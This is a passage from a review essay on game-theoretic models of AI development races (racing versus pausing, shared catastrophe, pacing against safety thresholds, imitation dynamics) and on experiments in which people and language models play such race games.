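Their main historical example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing their results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would finish, and funding and secrecy then increased. The physicist Edward Teller had feared that such a weapon might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that this was very unlikely, and although the worry persisted, the government went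 ahead with the first test. Growing decisiveness could explain this history, but so could the United States being at war by 1942.

The missile race of the late 1950s shows what false information can do. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of mass-producing missiles, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. Instead of giving up, the United States built faster. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and found that the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that proof of a large Soviet lead might have discouraged the Americans, whereas a boast only made them fear they were behind. I am not convinced

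 that the case fits the model well, since it measures missiles built and not precautions dropped.

In the *Safety Not Guaranteed* model, a laggard that is not very capable, or is only moderately hostile to the leader, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

### A choice between racing and pausing

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, replace the sliding scale of safety with two options, racing and pausing. Two states are working towards superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance at nearly all economically relevant work. A state that races has a safety level of 0.85, meaning a 15% chance of disaster if it wins, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses has a safety level of 1, meaning no chance of disaster if it wins.

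If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A disaster gives both states −C, and C has no upper limit, so a disaster can be far worse than losing. The chance of winning follows the formula in Emery-Xu and colleagues, with decisiveness m replaced by uncertainty, σ = 1/m.

Take two equal rivals with σ = 0.1 and C = 0. A state that races alone gains 0.15 in score, and 0.15 divided by 0.1 is 1.5, so it wins with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5)), or about 82%. If W is 0.5, the payoffs are:

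- both pause: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75
- racing alone: 0.82 × 0.85 + 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.79
- both race: 0.85 × 0.75 = 0.64
- pausing alone: 0.18 × 1 + 0.82 × 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.53

This is a prisoner's dilemma: racing beats pausing by 0.79 to 0.75 if the rival pauses and by 0.64 to 0.53 if it races. The same calculation for other values of W gives:

| | W = 0.2 | W = 0.5 | W = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
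| Race alone | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Both race | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Pause alone | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.18 |

When the winner's advantage (W) is below about 0.10, a state does better by pausing whatever its rival does. At W = 0.2 the game is a stag hunt, and a state should pause if it thinks its rival is more than about 31% likely to pause. The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma when W reaches about 0.39.

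A mistaken belief that the winner takes all can therefore create a trap. Suppose the true advantage is 0.2, but both governments think it is 0.5. Both race and end up with 0.77 each instead of 0.90. Inspections would be enough to prevent this if both governments knew the true figure. If the advantage really is 0.5, a penalty of 0.04 on racing is just enough to make joint pausing stable, and a penalty of 0.11 makes pausing better in every case.

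Even a true winner-takes-all race need not be a prisoner's dilemma if disaster is worse than defeat. With W = 1, joint pausing becomes stable once C exceeds about 1.6, that is, once a disaster is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If C exceeds 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does. If σ is 0.2, so that luck matters more, these thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. Governments that equate disaster with extinction might well put C above both thresholds.

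A long lead has a similar effect. If one state leads by 0.3 and σ is 0.1, it does better by pausing even when the winner takes everything. With W at 0.5, the laggard still races, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". The laggard wins only 18% of the time, so the chance of disaster is under 3%, compared with 15% when both race.

"Pausing" is a generous label in this model, because one state always builds superintelligence even if all of them pause. The model therefore cannot represent a ban under which nobody builds it. It also assumes that a pausing winner faces no risk and loses nothing from the delay. The assumption of no risk matters less than one might expect. If pausing left a 5% risk, the dilemma between equals would begin near 0.33 instead of 0.39. Roussel and colleagues also describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their equations some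 state always succeeds and σ only governs how much luck matters.

The seven writers argue that the perceived harm from a disaster is rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes. These are evidence of concern, but they don't show how governments weigh a disaster against losing to a rival. Two of the writers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published two of the public statements they cite.

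### Why a shared disaster might not deter anyone

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches almost the opposite conclusion about the cost of disaster. Two players are close to deploying artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do all the cognitive work humans can. It is worth V and costs I to deploy. It is safe with probability π, and otherwise costs each player D. If the follower gets a share S of a safe AGI's value, the payoffs are:

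Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The term (1 − π)D appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever V is above I / ((1 − 2S)π), a threshold that does not depend on D.

Suppose V is 100, I is 10, π is 0.8, D is 500 and the follower gets nothing. The leader expects 80 − 100 − 10 = −30 and the follower expects −100, so each player would rather deploy first, at an expected loss, than let the other do it. If D doubles, the payoffs become −130 and −200, and leading is still better by 70. Tan calls the range of V in which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". It runs from 12.5 to 137.5 when D is 500, and from 12.5 to 262.5 when D is 1,000.

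The result depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy anyway. The follower's −100 is the payoff from waiting while the other player goes ahead. If both wait, nobody deploys and each gets 0, which is better than −30, so the example is a stag hunt. A larger D makes joint waiting more attractive compared with deploying first. Tan defends the assumption by saying that the model describes a race already under way, in which the rival accelerates by default. That may be true of some races, but it rules out joint waiting, which is what an agreement would try to bring about.

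The cancellation also requires both players' systems to be equally safe. Suppose a rival that deployed second would have time to raise its safety to 0.9. With D at 500, our player would still deploy first, but with D at 1,000 it would wait, because waiting yields −100 and deploying first yields −130. The effect reverses if the player thinks its rival is more careless. With the rival's safety at 0.7, raising D from 500 to 1,000 increases the advantage of leading from 120 to 170. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium". A developer can therefore race because it fears AI, and two developers can do so at once if each believes it is the safer one.

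Tan proposes sharing the prize and making developers post a deposit they forfeit if they deploy without a safety certificate. In the example, the follower would need about 48% of the value to bring deployment back to the socially best point. The deposit would have to be twice D, or ten times what the AGI is worth. Tan concedes that nobody could post that much against a global catastrophe, and sees deposits as more useful against smaller disasters.

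The two 2026 models lead to different predictions about how a warning, such as a limited AI disaster, would affect the race. Tan expects such a disaster to leave the race unchanged unless it leads to new rules, because a higher D cancels out. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, it could raise C enough to make a joint pause stable. Which prediction is better depends on whether developers see a rival's deployment as inevitable or as something their own restraint could affect.

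*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that would all lose their stakes if any one of them caused a catastrophe. Each lab's speed adds to the danger, so a lab that slows down alone still removes some risk. In the main scenario, racing labs take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses the best human experts, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on research would stretch this to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4%. Gan attributes the gap between these outcomes to the labs' contest for the commercial prize and their disregard for the harm they do to each other. Removing the contest first would close more than 90% of the gap, but the contest's share falls to 65% when Gan averages over both orders of removal.

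These figures illustrate a scenario and do not estimate the real danger. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then sets the contest's strength so that labs in the model would race that fast despite the risk. If the risk at full speed were below about 12%, labs would go at least that fast without a contest. So the prize explains reckless speed only if developers believe the danger is high.

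*Racing to the Precipice* warns that knowing how capable a rival is can make a race more dangerous. Gan's result on open source also qualifies this warning. If every lab immediately published its capability findings, all would have the same capability and no reason to race, so they would slow to the coordinated pace. Real releases are late and incomplete, so they would slow the race less.

### What a single choice leaves out

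Each state in the moratorium model chooses once, so a lone pauser keeps pausing while its rival sprints, which is partly why it gets only 0.53. A real government that noticed the sprint could start racing again, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but it might notice too late if the rival kept to the pause until it was close to finishing. One-shot models can't show whether the government is more likely to notice in time or too late, though economists have other models for rivals who observe and respond to each other over time. Tan's model has the same limitation even though it is set in continuous time, because its thresholds come from a single comparison at the moment of deployment.

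The conditions of a race can also change partway through. Emery-Xu and colleagues hold decisiveness fixed, although in their own history of the atomic bomb the race became more decisive. Two governments might agree to pause while success still seems to depend on luck, when each needs only assurance that the other will pause too. A few years later, they might find that either could win by cheating. Their agreement would need some form of enforcement before then.

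Most of these models also stop when somebody wins. But a loser could still build its own system, perhaps with fewer precautions, so a careful winner would not end the danger unless it could persuade or prevent the others. A state also contains players with different interests. Roussel and colleagues give the example of a US governing party that wants to keep the presidency at the next election, which may choose differently from a country that cares about the next fifty years.

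## Race models in which rivals slow down without being forced

Developers choose their pace repeatedly, so rivals may later punish one that cheats today. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the threat of racing forever keeps developers A and B careful if the weight each gives the next round relative to the present one, δ, is at least (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5. This assumes that each notices the other's cheating after one round. If B needs k rounds to notice, A collects 5 in each of them before its payoff falls to 1, and the condition becomes δ^k ≥ 0.5. δ must then be at least 0.84 for a lag of four rounds and 0.94 for a lag of twelve.

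A low δ can come from impatience or from doubt that there will be a next round. A perfectly patient developer that thinks the race has a 20% chance of ending after any given round has a δ of 0.8. It stays careful if its rival would notice cheating within three rounds, and cheats if its rival would take four rounds to notice.

A decisive prize weakens the threat further, because nobody can punish a cheater who has already won. If δ is 0.9, permanent care is worth 30, while cheating is worth 14 (5 now and 1 in every later round). If one round of cheating also has some chance of winning the whole race, and victory is worth 100 in the next round, cheating is the better choice when that chance is above about 20%. If victory is worth 1,000, a chance of 2% is enough. Two developers might therefore cooperate for years and then cheat once they have a good enough chance of winning.

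Even without fear of retaliation, rivals sometimes have enough reason to slow down, because each loses if either causes a disaster.

### A race against a rising safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-maximising AI firms would slow down without a government making them. Each firm continuously chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). Its capability, A, is its starting level plus the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or of society's preparations, rises at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1.

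There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can strike at any time and end both firms' profits for good. The hazard, meaning the rate at which disasters strike, depends on how far the more capable firm is ahead of safety. A pause doesn't remove the danger at once, because existing models stay above the threshold until safety catches up.

Before any disaster, firm i earns profits at the rate

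exp(αAᵢ − βAⱼ)

where α measures how much its own progress raises its profits and β how much its rival's progress lowers them. Since α is larger than β, both firms' profits grow if they advance together. Firm i's payoff is

Vᵢ = ∫ exp(−rt − Λₜ) · exp(αAᵢ − βAⱼ) dt

where r is the discount rate and Λₜ is the hazard accumulated by time t. The first factor shrinks profits that are far off or that the firm may not survive to earn.

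Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. Under racing, both firms go at full speed whatever happens. Pacing has more parts:

- A firm that is behind races until it catches up.
- A firm that is ahead may run some way past the threshold, but then pauses until safety or its rival catches up. If safety is too far behind, it never pauses.
- Firms that are level race up to the threshold and then move along it at speed g. If they start a little above it, they pause. If they start far above it, they race, because waiting for safety would take too long.

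Both strategies depend only on where the firms and the threshold are now, not on who broke a promise. A firm that breaks away from joint pacing gains almost nothing, because its rival follows at full speed and stays right behind it, so both end up racing. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a cheater always earns a payoff of 5 for at least one round before anyone responds.

For a numerical case, let α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, and let the hazard be 0.9 anywhere above the threshold. If one unit of time is ten years, the firms discount profits at 30% a year and a race carries a risk of about 9% a year. Both firms start level, on the threshold. Per unit of current profit, their payoffs are:

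- joint pacing: 1 / (r − g(α − β)) = 1 / 2.5 = 0.40
- joint racing: 1 / (r − (α − β) + 0.9) = 1 / 2.9 = 0.345

Joint pacing leaves both firms better off than racing whenever the hazard is above (1 − g)(α − β), which is 0.5 here. Above that level, pacing is also an equilibrium, but racing may be one too. If both firms slow from full speed to half speed, each gives up 0.5 in profit growth to avoid a hazard of 0.9, so both are better off. A leader that slows alone gives up (1 − g)α, or 1, because its rival's progress keeps reducing its profits. That loss is larger than the 0.9 hazard it avoids, so the leader is better off racing.

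Suppose one firm is on the threshold and leads by 0.1. If it paces until its rival catches up, and the rival then paces too, the leader's payoff is 0.370. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety and gets 0.340. Racing from the start would have given it 0.345. So whether the leader should slow down depends on what it expects its rival to do after catching up.

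| Hazard in the example | General condition | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | below (1 − g)(α − β) | racing only |
| 0.5 to 1 | between the two cutoffs | racing and pacing |
| above 1 | above (1 − g)α | pacing only |

If the hazard grows with distance, the relevant figure is the "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give joint racing the same value. "Pacing only" refers only to these two strategies, and there may be other equilibria.

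In the lowest range of hazards, the firms race because they prefer it, as in Deadlock, so they are not in a multipolar trap. With a hazard of 0.4, for example, their payoff is 0.417 from joint racing and 0.40 from joint pacing. Everyone else might object, since a permanent race at any constant hazard eventually ends in disaster. The middle range resembles a stag hunt, where firms will pace if they are assured that their rivals will too. No range resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which firms would want joint pacing but be unable to sustain it. This result is hopeful for voluntary agreements, but it depends heavily on the firms being able to observe each other.

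Fudenberg and Koh also let firms punish any departure from the agreed pace by racing forever afterward. If the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, permanent pacing is possible exactly when it is more profitable than joint racing, so the threat doesn't widen the range of conditions under which firms can sustain it. If profits grow fast enough, the threat can also support a less safe form of cooperation, in which two firms take turns developing beyond the safety threshold and both earn more than they would from pacing.

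Faster safety progress favours pacing, because a paced firm then gives up less growth. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the cutoffs fall to 0.4 and 0.8, so racing is no longer an equilibrium at a hazard of 0.9. But if the danger is slight just above the threshold and grows steadily with distance, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can. Patience also favours pacing when the hazard grows with distance, since patient firms care more about the later, more dangerous years of a race. Patience makes no difference when the hazard is constant.

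### What happens when firms hide their best models

AI companies use new models internally before they release them. To represent this, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a model becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only after a fixed lag. A firm can then build a lead by racing in secret and keep that lead once its rival finds out.

In the numerical case, joint pacing lasts if the lag is at most 0.61 units of time, or about six years if a unit is ten years. By then a cheater's lead would let it earn about 36% more than if its rival were level with it. With a hazard of 0.6 instead of 0.9, the longest tolerable lag falls to about ten months. With longer lags, the firms are back in a prisoner's dilemma, where both would be better off pacing but each gains by racing in secret. If the hazard is above 1, joint pacing can last with any lag. Under the looser definition of equilibrium that Fudenberg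 and Koh use here, joint racing can also persist at every hazard, because a firm that is level with a racing rival doesn't reduce the danger by slowing alone.

The assumption that a model is harmless until release looks doubtful. Fudenberg and Koh themselves cite a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, on the risks from AI agents that companies use internally. If hidden models are dangerous, secret racing is worse for the cheater than calculated, but it also endangers a rival who thinks the agreement is holding.

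An earlier paper by the same economists, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models a race with no safety threshold, in which a firm that stops can never start again. The hazard rises as the leading firm advances and disappears once both firms have stopped. In one example the hazard starts at 0.2. If the two firms could make a binding agreement, they would stop when it reached 0.3, where the danger of going further outweighs the growth in the market. Without one, they may carry on until it reaches 0.8, because each also counts the customers it could take from the other. At 0.8 even a firm racing alone would rather stop, so each firm knows that if it stops and the other sees this, the other will stop too. The race therefore goes no further than 0.8 if the firms can observe each other perfectly.

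If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, they may race forever. In another example, a race carries a 63% chance of disaster each year. Racing forever is an equilibrium if a firm would need more than 15 years on average to learn that its rival had stopped. A lag that long is hard to imagine, so slow detection alone would rarely keep firms from stopping a race this dangerous.

Trust is a more serious problem. Suppose each firm thinks that its rival is probably a fanatic that will never stop, and gives only an 8% chance that it is rational. Faster detection then first hurts and later helps:

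- If detection takes more than about 28 months on average, rational firms can agree to stop on the same day. Waiting to see whether the other really stopped would mean too long a spell of danger.
- If it takes between 7 and 28 months, waiting is cheap enough that each prefers to let the other go first. Nobody stops, and the race ends in disaster.
- If it takes less than about 7 months, a firm can afford to stop first and count on a rational rival to follow soon.

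The middle range disappears once each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational above about 12%. These figures are low because the danger in the example is so great, and a smaller danger would require more trust. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that openness can also backfire when two rivals learn from it that they are nearly level. *Racing to Ruin* adds that better monitoring can break up an agreement between firms that hardly trust each other, unless the improvement is large.

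### Waiting to learn

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the safety threshold rises at the same speed whatever the firms do. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models states that learn about a technology over time and must decide whether to use it before they understand it. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and may move up a level after each period. It can wait, use the most powerful version it can build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. At level 3, the technology is safe and certain to work. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by e, which represents the enmity between the states.

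In one of their examples, e = 0.3, one state is at level 2 and the other is at level 1, and each has a 25% chance of learning more in any period. If the most powerful version has a 16% chance of causing a disaster when a state uses it, both states use it at once, and the race ends in disaster about 17% of the time. If the chance is 22%, both wait, and they use the weaker version, which has a 5% risk, only if the laggard catches up before the leader reaches level 3. The race then ends in disaster about 4% of the time, at least in the safest equilibrium. Reducing the powerful version's risk from 22% to 16% would therefore make the race about four times as dangerous.

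Lowering the hazard of outrunning the safety threshold can also make the outcome worse in Fudenberg and Koh's numerical case. Permanent safety is possible at a hazard of 0.6, but at 0.4 both firms race until disaster. Safety research can still reduce the total risk if the improvement is large enough, or if states would use the technology regardless. Faster progress on the safety threshold also helps in Fudenberg and Koh's model, unlike a modest cut in the hazard.

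When the states are more hostile (e = 0.6 instead of 0.3), the powerful version has to be riskier before they hold back. A very hostile laggard will gamble on its poorly understood technology if that technology has a decent chance of working. Helping this laggard catch up could make the race safer, because it could then get the same performance from a version it understands. But helping a laggard that is too weak to gamble could lead it to gamble.

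A leader might instead give the laggard an incentive to stay out. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can be self-enforcing, but when the rewards of being ahead are high, it works only if the gap between the two is moderate.

### Races in which teams copy the winners

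The developers in these models calculate many moves ahead, but real developers may simply imitate whoever is doing well. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of 100 teams that meet in pairs to race for a large prize. Safe teams give up some of their payoff and move at speed 1. Unsafe teams move at a speed s greater than 1, but each loses everything with probability p. Teams tend to copy others that earn more.

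If the race is short, the final prize matters far more than any earnings along the way. Set half the prize per round of safe development at 0.5. Two safe teams then get 0.5 each. Two unsafe teams finish s times as fast but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − p, so they get 0.5s(1 − p) each. An unsafe team that meets a safe one takes the whole prize and gets s(1 − p), while the safe team gets nothing. All teams together do better by being safe if p is above 1 − 1/s, but copying leads them to safety only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s). With s = 1.5, these limits are 33% and 78%:

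| Chance that an unsafe team loses everything | What is best for the teams together | What copying leads to | Effect of regulating unsafe teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 33% | unsafe | unsafe | holds back useful innovation |
| 33% to 78% | safe | unsafe | helps |
| above 78% | safe | safe | unnecessary |

The middle range contains both of the games compared in earlier sections. At p = 60%, an unsafe team gets 0.6 against a safe one, more than the 0.5 it would get if both were safe, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At p = 70%, the unsafe team gets only 0.45, so the game is a stag hunt. Teams that copy each other still drift towards unsafe development, because a safe team gets nothing against an unsafe one.

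Han and colleagues also include teams that start out safe and then copy what their opponent did in the previous round. Including them doesn't change the limits in a short race, because an unsafe team gets too far ahead for retaliation to matter, which fits the point about decisive prizes. In a long race, where earnings along the way outweigh the prize, safe and reciprocating teams take over. Teams can then even be more cautious than is best for them as a group, reversing the conflict between private and common interest.

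The 33% limit is not a guide to how much AI risk is acceptable. Han and colleagues measure welfare by the teams' average earnings, and in the main version of the model a disaster ruins only the team that caused it. They find the same limits in short races when the racers share the damage, but people outside the race still don't count. If a failure could kill bystanders, much of the innovation counted as useful in the model would not be useful. The table applies better to a product that might bankrupt its maker.

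In a later version, safe teams can slow down unsafe ones by also slowing themselves, for example by reporting misconduct or refusing to share research. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, find that such sanctions reduce unsafe development in the middle range even when they slow the punisher as much as the target. But sanctions that slow the target a lot and the punisher only a little also suppress risk-taking below 33%, where the teams would gain from it. Rewards that speed up safe teams avoid this problem, though they usually reduce unsafe development less in the middle range. Han and colleagues therefore favour rewards while a technology's danger is unknown, and sanctions once it is clearly high.

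Regulators may not learn how risky a technology is until it is in wide use and hard to control. To work around this, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, propose letting teams promise each other to be safe and penalizing only those that break their promise. In their model, when the risk is intermediate, the most successful teams are safe with partners who also promise, punish those who cheat, and act unsafely against anyone who refuses to promise. Most teams make no promise and innovate freely when the risk is low, and are safe without a promise when it is very high. If punishment burdens the punisher too much for the effect it has, though, some teams promise and cheat.

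This scheme's weakness for frontier AI is that developers are free to refuse. A refusal does little harm if a reckless team ruins only itself, but if the danger falls on everyone, a careful developer that responds by developing unsafely adds to the risk it wanted to avoid.

### More firms, disputed risks and newcomers

Both models by Fudenberg and Koh have only two firms. With perfect observation, the upper limit on the race in *Racing to Ruin* also holds for larger groups, because each firm that stops knows the others will see it stop. Otherwise, adding competitors seems to make restraint less likely. Han and colleagues find that in short races, the range of conditions in which copying leads to safety disappears when there are more teams, because a single unsafe team can win.

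Adding a third firm to the numerical case has a similar effect. Suppose its progress lowered the others' profits as much as a second firm's does. Three firms racing together would then see no profit growth (2 − 1 − 1 = 0), so joint pacing would be more profitable at any hazard above zero. But a leader that slowed alone would still give up 1 in growth. Extra competitors can therefore make restraint more valuable to the group without making it easier for one firm to slow down first.

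All these calculations also depend on the firms agreeing about the hazard. If one firm in the numerical case puts the hazard at 0.4 and the other at 0.9, the first expects more from racing than from pacing. It can get at least the joint-racing payoff by racing from the threshold, whatever the other does, so it has no reason to accept a slower pace, and the least worried firm sets the speed. Evidence that persuades the sceptics could matter more than any penalty. The firms would also have to agree on where the safety threshold is, which nobody can measure.

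Some of the simplifications make pacing look harder than it is. Fudenberg and Koh leave out the cost of development, so their firms save nothing by slowing down. The firms also care only about lost profits. They would pace over a wider range of hazards if they gave any weight to the harm a disaster does to other people.

Newcomers make it harder for rivals to slow down voluntarily. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* the hazard depends only on the most capable firm, so a newcomer that races past the safety threshold brings the danger back for everyone. Even one that stays behind can weaken an agreement by taking customers. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, if outside competition reduced the reward for joint care from 3 to 2 and left the other payoffs unchanged, sustaining cooperation would require a δ of at least 0.75 instead of 0.5. A slow pace also gives outsiders more time to catch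 up. Even two leading developers that trusted each other completely might refuse to slow down unless newcomers had to accept the same limits or found it very expensive to reach the frontier.

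## Race experiments with people and AI models

In the race models, developers either calculate their best move or copy whoever earns most. Experiments can test how people behave when they face similar choices, and some researchers now put AI models in the same position. The stakes in these experiments are small or imaginary, and the experimenter decides the consequences of racing.

### People racing for two pounds

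Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people play companies in a technological race. In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development at the same time, then saw each other's choice. A safe choice moved a player one step forward, and an unsafe one moved them a step and a half. Unsafe development also earned more in every round. Against a safe rival it earned 2.4 units, compared with 1 for safe development, and against an unsafe rival it earned 2, compared with 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on it had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who was ahead at the end got 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

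Only the winner then risks a setback, which means losing everything, including the prize. The chance of a setback is the winner's share of unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. If the maximum is 60%, a winner who was unsafe in half the rounds has a 30% chance of losing everything.

Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the expected length, and each player makes the same choice throughout. A player's expected earnings are then:

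| | Cap of 10% | Cap of 60% | Cap of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe against a safe rival | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Both unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Safe against an unsafe rival | 5 | 5 | 5 |

With the lowest cap, the game is Deadlock, because both players earn slightly more by racing together than by being safe together. With the two higher caps, it is a stag hunt. But against a rival who is always safe, a player can win the whole prize with a single unsafe choice in nine rounds, which carries only a 10% risk even under the 90% cap. That player can expect about 99 units instead of 59. The cap therefore discourages constant racing much more than brief racing.

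Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. From the second round on, participants chose unsafe development 64% of the time under the 10% cap and 56% under both the 60% and 90% caps. The researchers had predicted that people would be safer under the 90% cap than under the 60% cap, and that people's appetite for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, would affect how they played. The data supported neither prediction.

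Even the drop from 64% to 56% is doubtful. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% cap after seeing their first results and recruited participants for it later. About 69% of the participants under the 10% cap came from South Africa, compared with 23% under the 60% cap, so the groups differed in more than the risk they faced. The drop is not statistically significant once the analysis adjusts for nationality and other characteristics and allows for partners influencing each other.

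The rival's last move seemed to matter more. Among players who had just chosen safe development, the odds of choosing unsafe development next were about 1.9 times as high if their rival had just chosen it. This fits the idea that people answer restraint with restraint, which is necessary for cooperation to last in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. But Fernández Domingos and Han looked for this pattern only after their predictions had failed. In a model that accounts for each pair's general level of unsafe play, the odds ratio falls to about 1.3 and could be due to chance. Perhaps an early exchange influences how both players act for the whole race, and the rival's latest move adds little.

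The effect in the paper's title is weaker still. Players who were behind were more likely to be unsafe after rounds in which both players had been safe, but this was statistically significant only in some versions of the analysis. After a player's own unsafe choice, the estimated effect is reversed. The experiment also cannot show that competition made anyone less safe, because every participant had a rival. Showing that would require a comparison group developing alone with the same payoffs and risks.

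The biggest difference from AI is that only the winner is at risk. Someone who plays safe while a rival races loses the prize but keeps their other earnings, however reckless the rival was. If the setback wiped out both players' earnings, people might hold back to protect each other, or they might race more because holding back would no longer keep them safe. The experiment does not test either possibility. Sharing the setback would not change the incentives much, though, since the loser has only about 5 units to lose and the prize is 100. It is hard to create a disaster bad enough to deter racing, as in the model by Roussel and colleagues, when only a few pounds are at stake.

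### AI models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models, each playing against a copy of itself. Fernández Domingos and Han were among the co-authors. Five of the models made unsafe choices at these rates, with people's rates from the second round on for comparison:

| | Cap of 10% | Cap of 60% | Cap of 90% |
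|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

The other two models were more cautious than people. Over the first five rounds, Claude Sonnet 5 made unsafe choices 22% of the time and Claude Opus 5 33%, compared with 56% for people. Opus 5 raced almost constantly when the risk was low and almost never when it was high. A model that raced only under the 10% cap would make unsafe choices about 33% of the time, and this policy also earns two matched players the most in the nine-round example.

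People varied far more than copies of any one model did. Pham and colleagues grouped the races by their sequences of moves and found eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 used only two. GPT-5.4 nano was unsafe about as often as people were, but its rival's last move barely predicted its next choice, whereas for people that was the best predictor. If a developer paused to encourage a rival like this to pause, the rival might not respond.

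People's appetite for risk had almost no relation to how they played, but instructions greatly changed the models' behaviour. When Pham and colleagues described a model's company executive as the most risk-seeking of six types instead of the least, the share of unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. If companies let AI agents make such decisions, the agents' caution may depend largely on who writes the instructions.

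Pham and colleagues have results from only two small OpenAI models for races with three to five players. GPT-5 nano was unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. GPT-5.4 nano stayed between 84% and 87%. Neither rate rises steadily with the number of players, but this is a poor test of the claim in *Racing to the Precipice* that extra teams make a race more dangerous, because adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions. Each combination of model, cap and group size also had only ten races.

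It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues ran their main comprehension test on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. In a separate test, it never chose unsafe development when the rules came with a story about technology, but did so up to about a third of the time when the same rules came with other stories. Larger models probably follow the game better, but a similar check on each would make their results easier to interpret.

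### Standard games told as stories

In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested models on stories that sound more like real decisions. They had GPT-5.1 select 604 risks that involve strategic choices by several actors from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which lists about 1,600 AI risks. GPT-5.1 then matched each risk to whichever of six standard two-player games could describe it, wrote a scenario for every match and rated the results. The researchers removed scenarios with low ratings, which left 1,535, including 490 prisoner's dilemmas and 317 stag hunts. In one prisoner's dilemma, a defence minister must choose between limiting autonomous weapons and speeding up their deployment while a rival state faces the same choice.

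On average, each of the 604 risks matched three of the six games. The same risk can become a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, depending on the payoffs the scenario assigns. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about which game AI developers are in, though it does show how models behave once the payoffs are fixed.

Across 15 models, each playing both sides, the pair reached the outcome with the highest total payoff in 61% of scenarios. In the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, that outcome requires both sides to cooperate. The differences between models were large:

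| | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% |
| Average of all 15 | 47% | 57% |

Gemini 3 Flash behaves roughly as game theory recommends. It defects in the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting always pays more, and cooperates in the stag hunt, where cooperating pays best if the other players cooperate too. Claude 4.5 Opus and GPT-5.2 do the reverse, cooperating more in the prisoner's dilemma than in the stag hunt. One possible reason is that defecting looks like a betrayal in a prisoner's dilemma story but can look like the cautious choice in a stag hunt story. If so, these two models respond more to how the options sound than to the payoffs.

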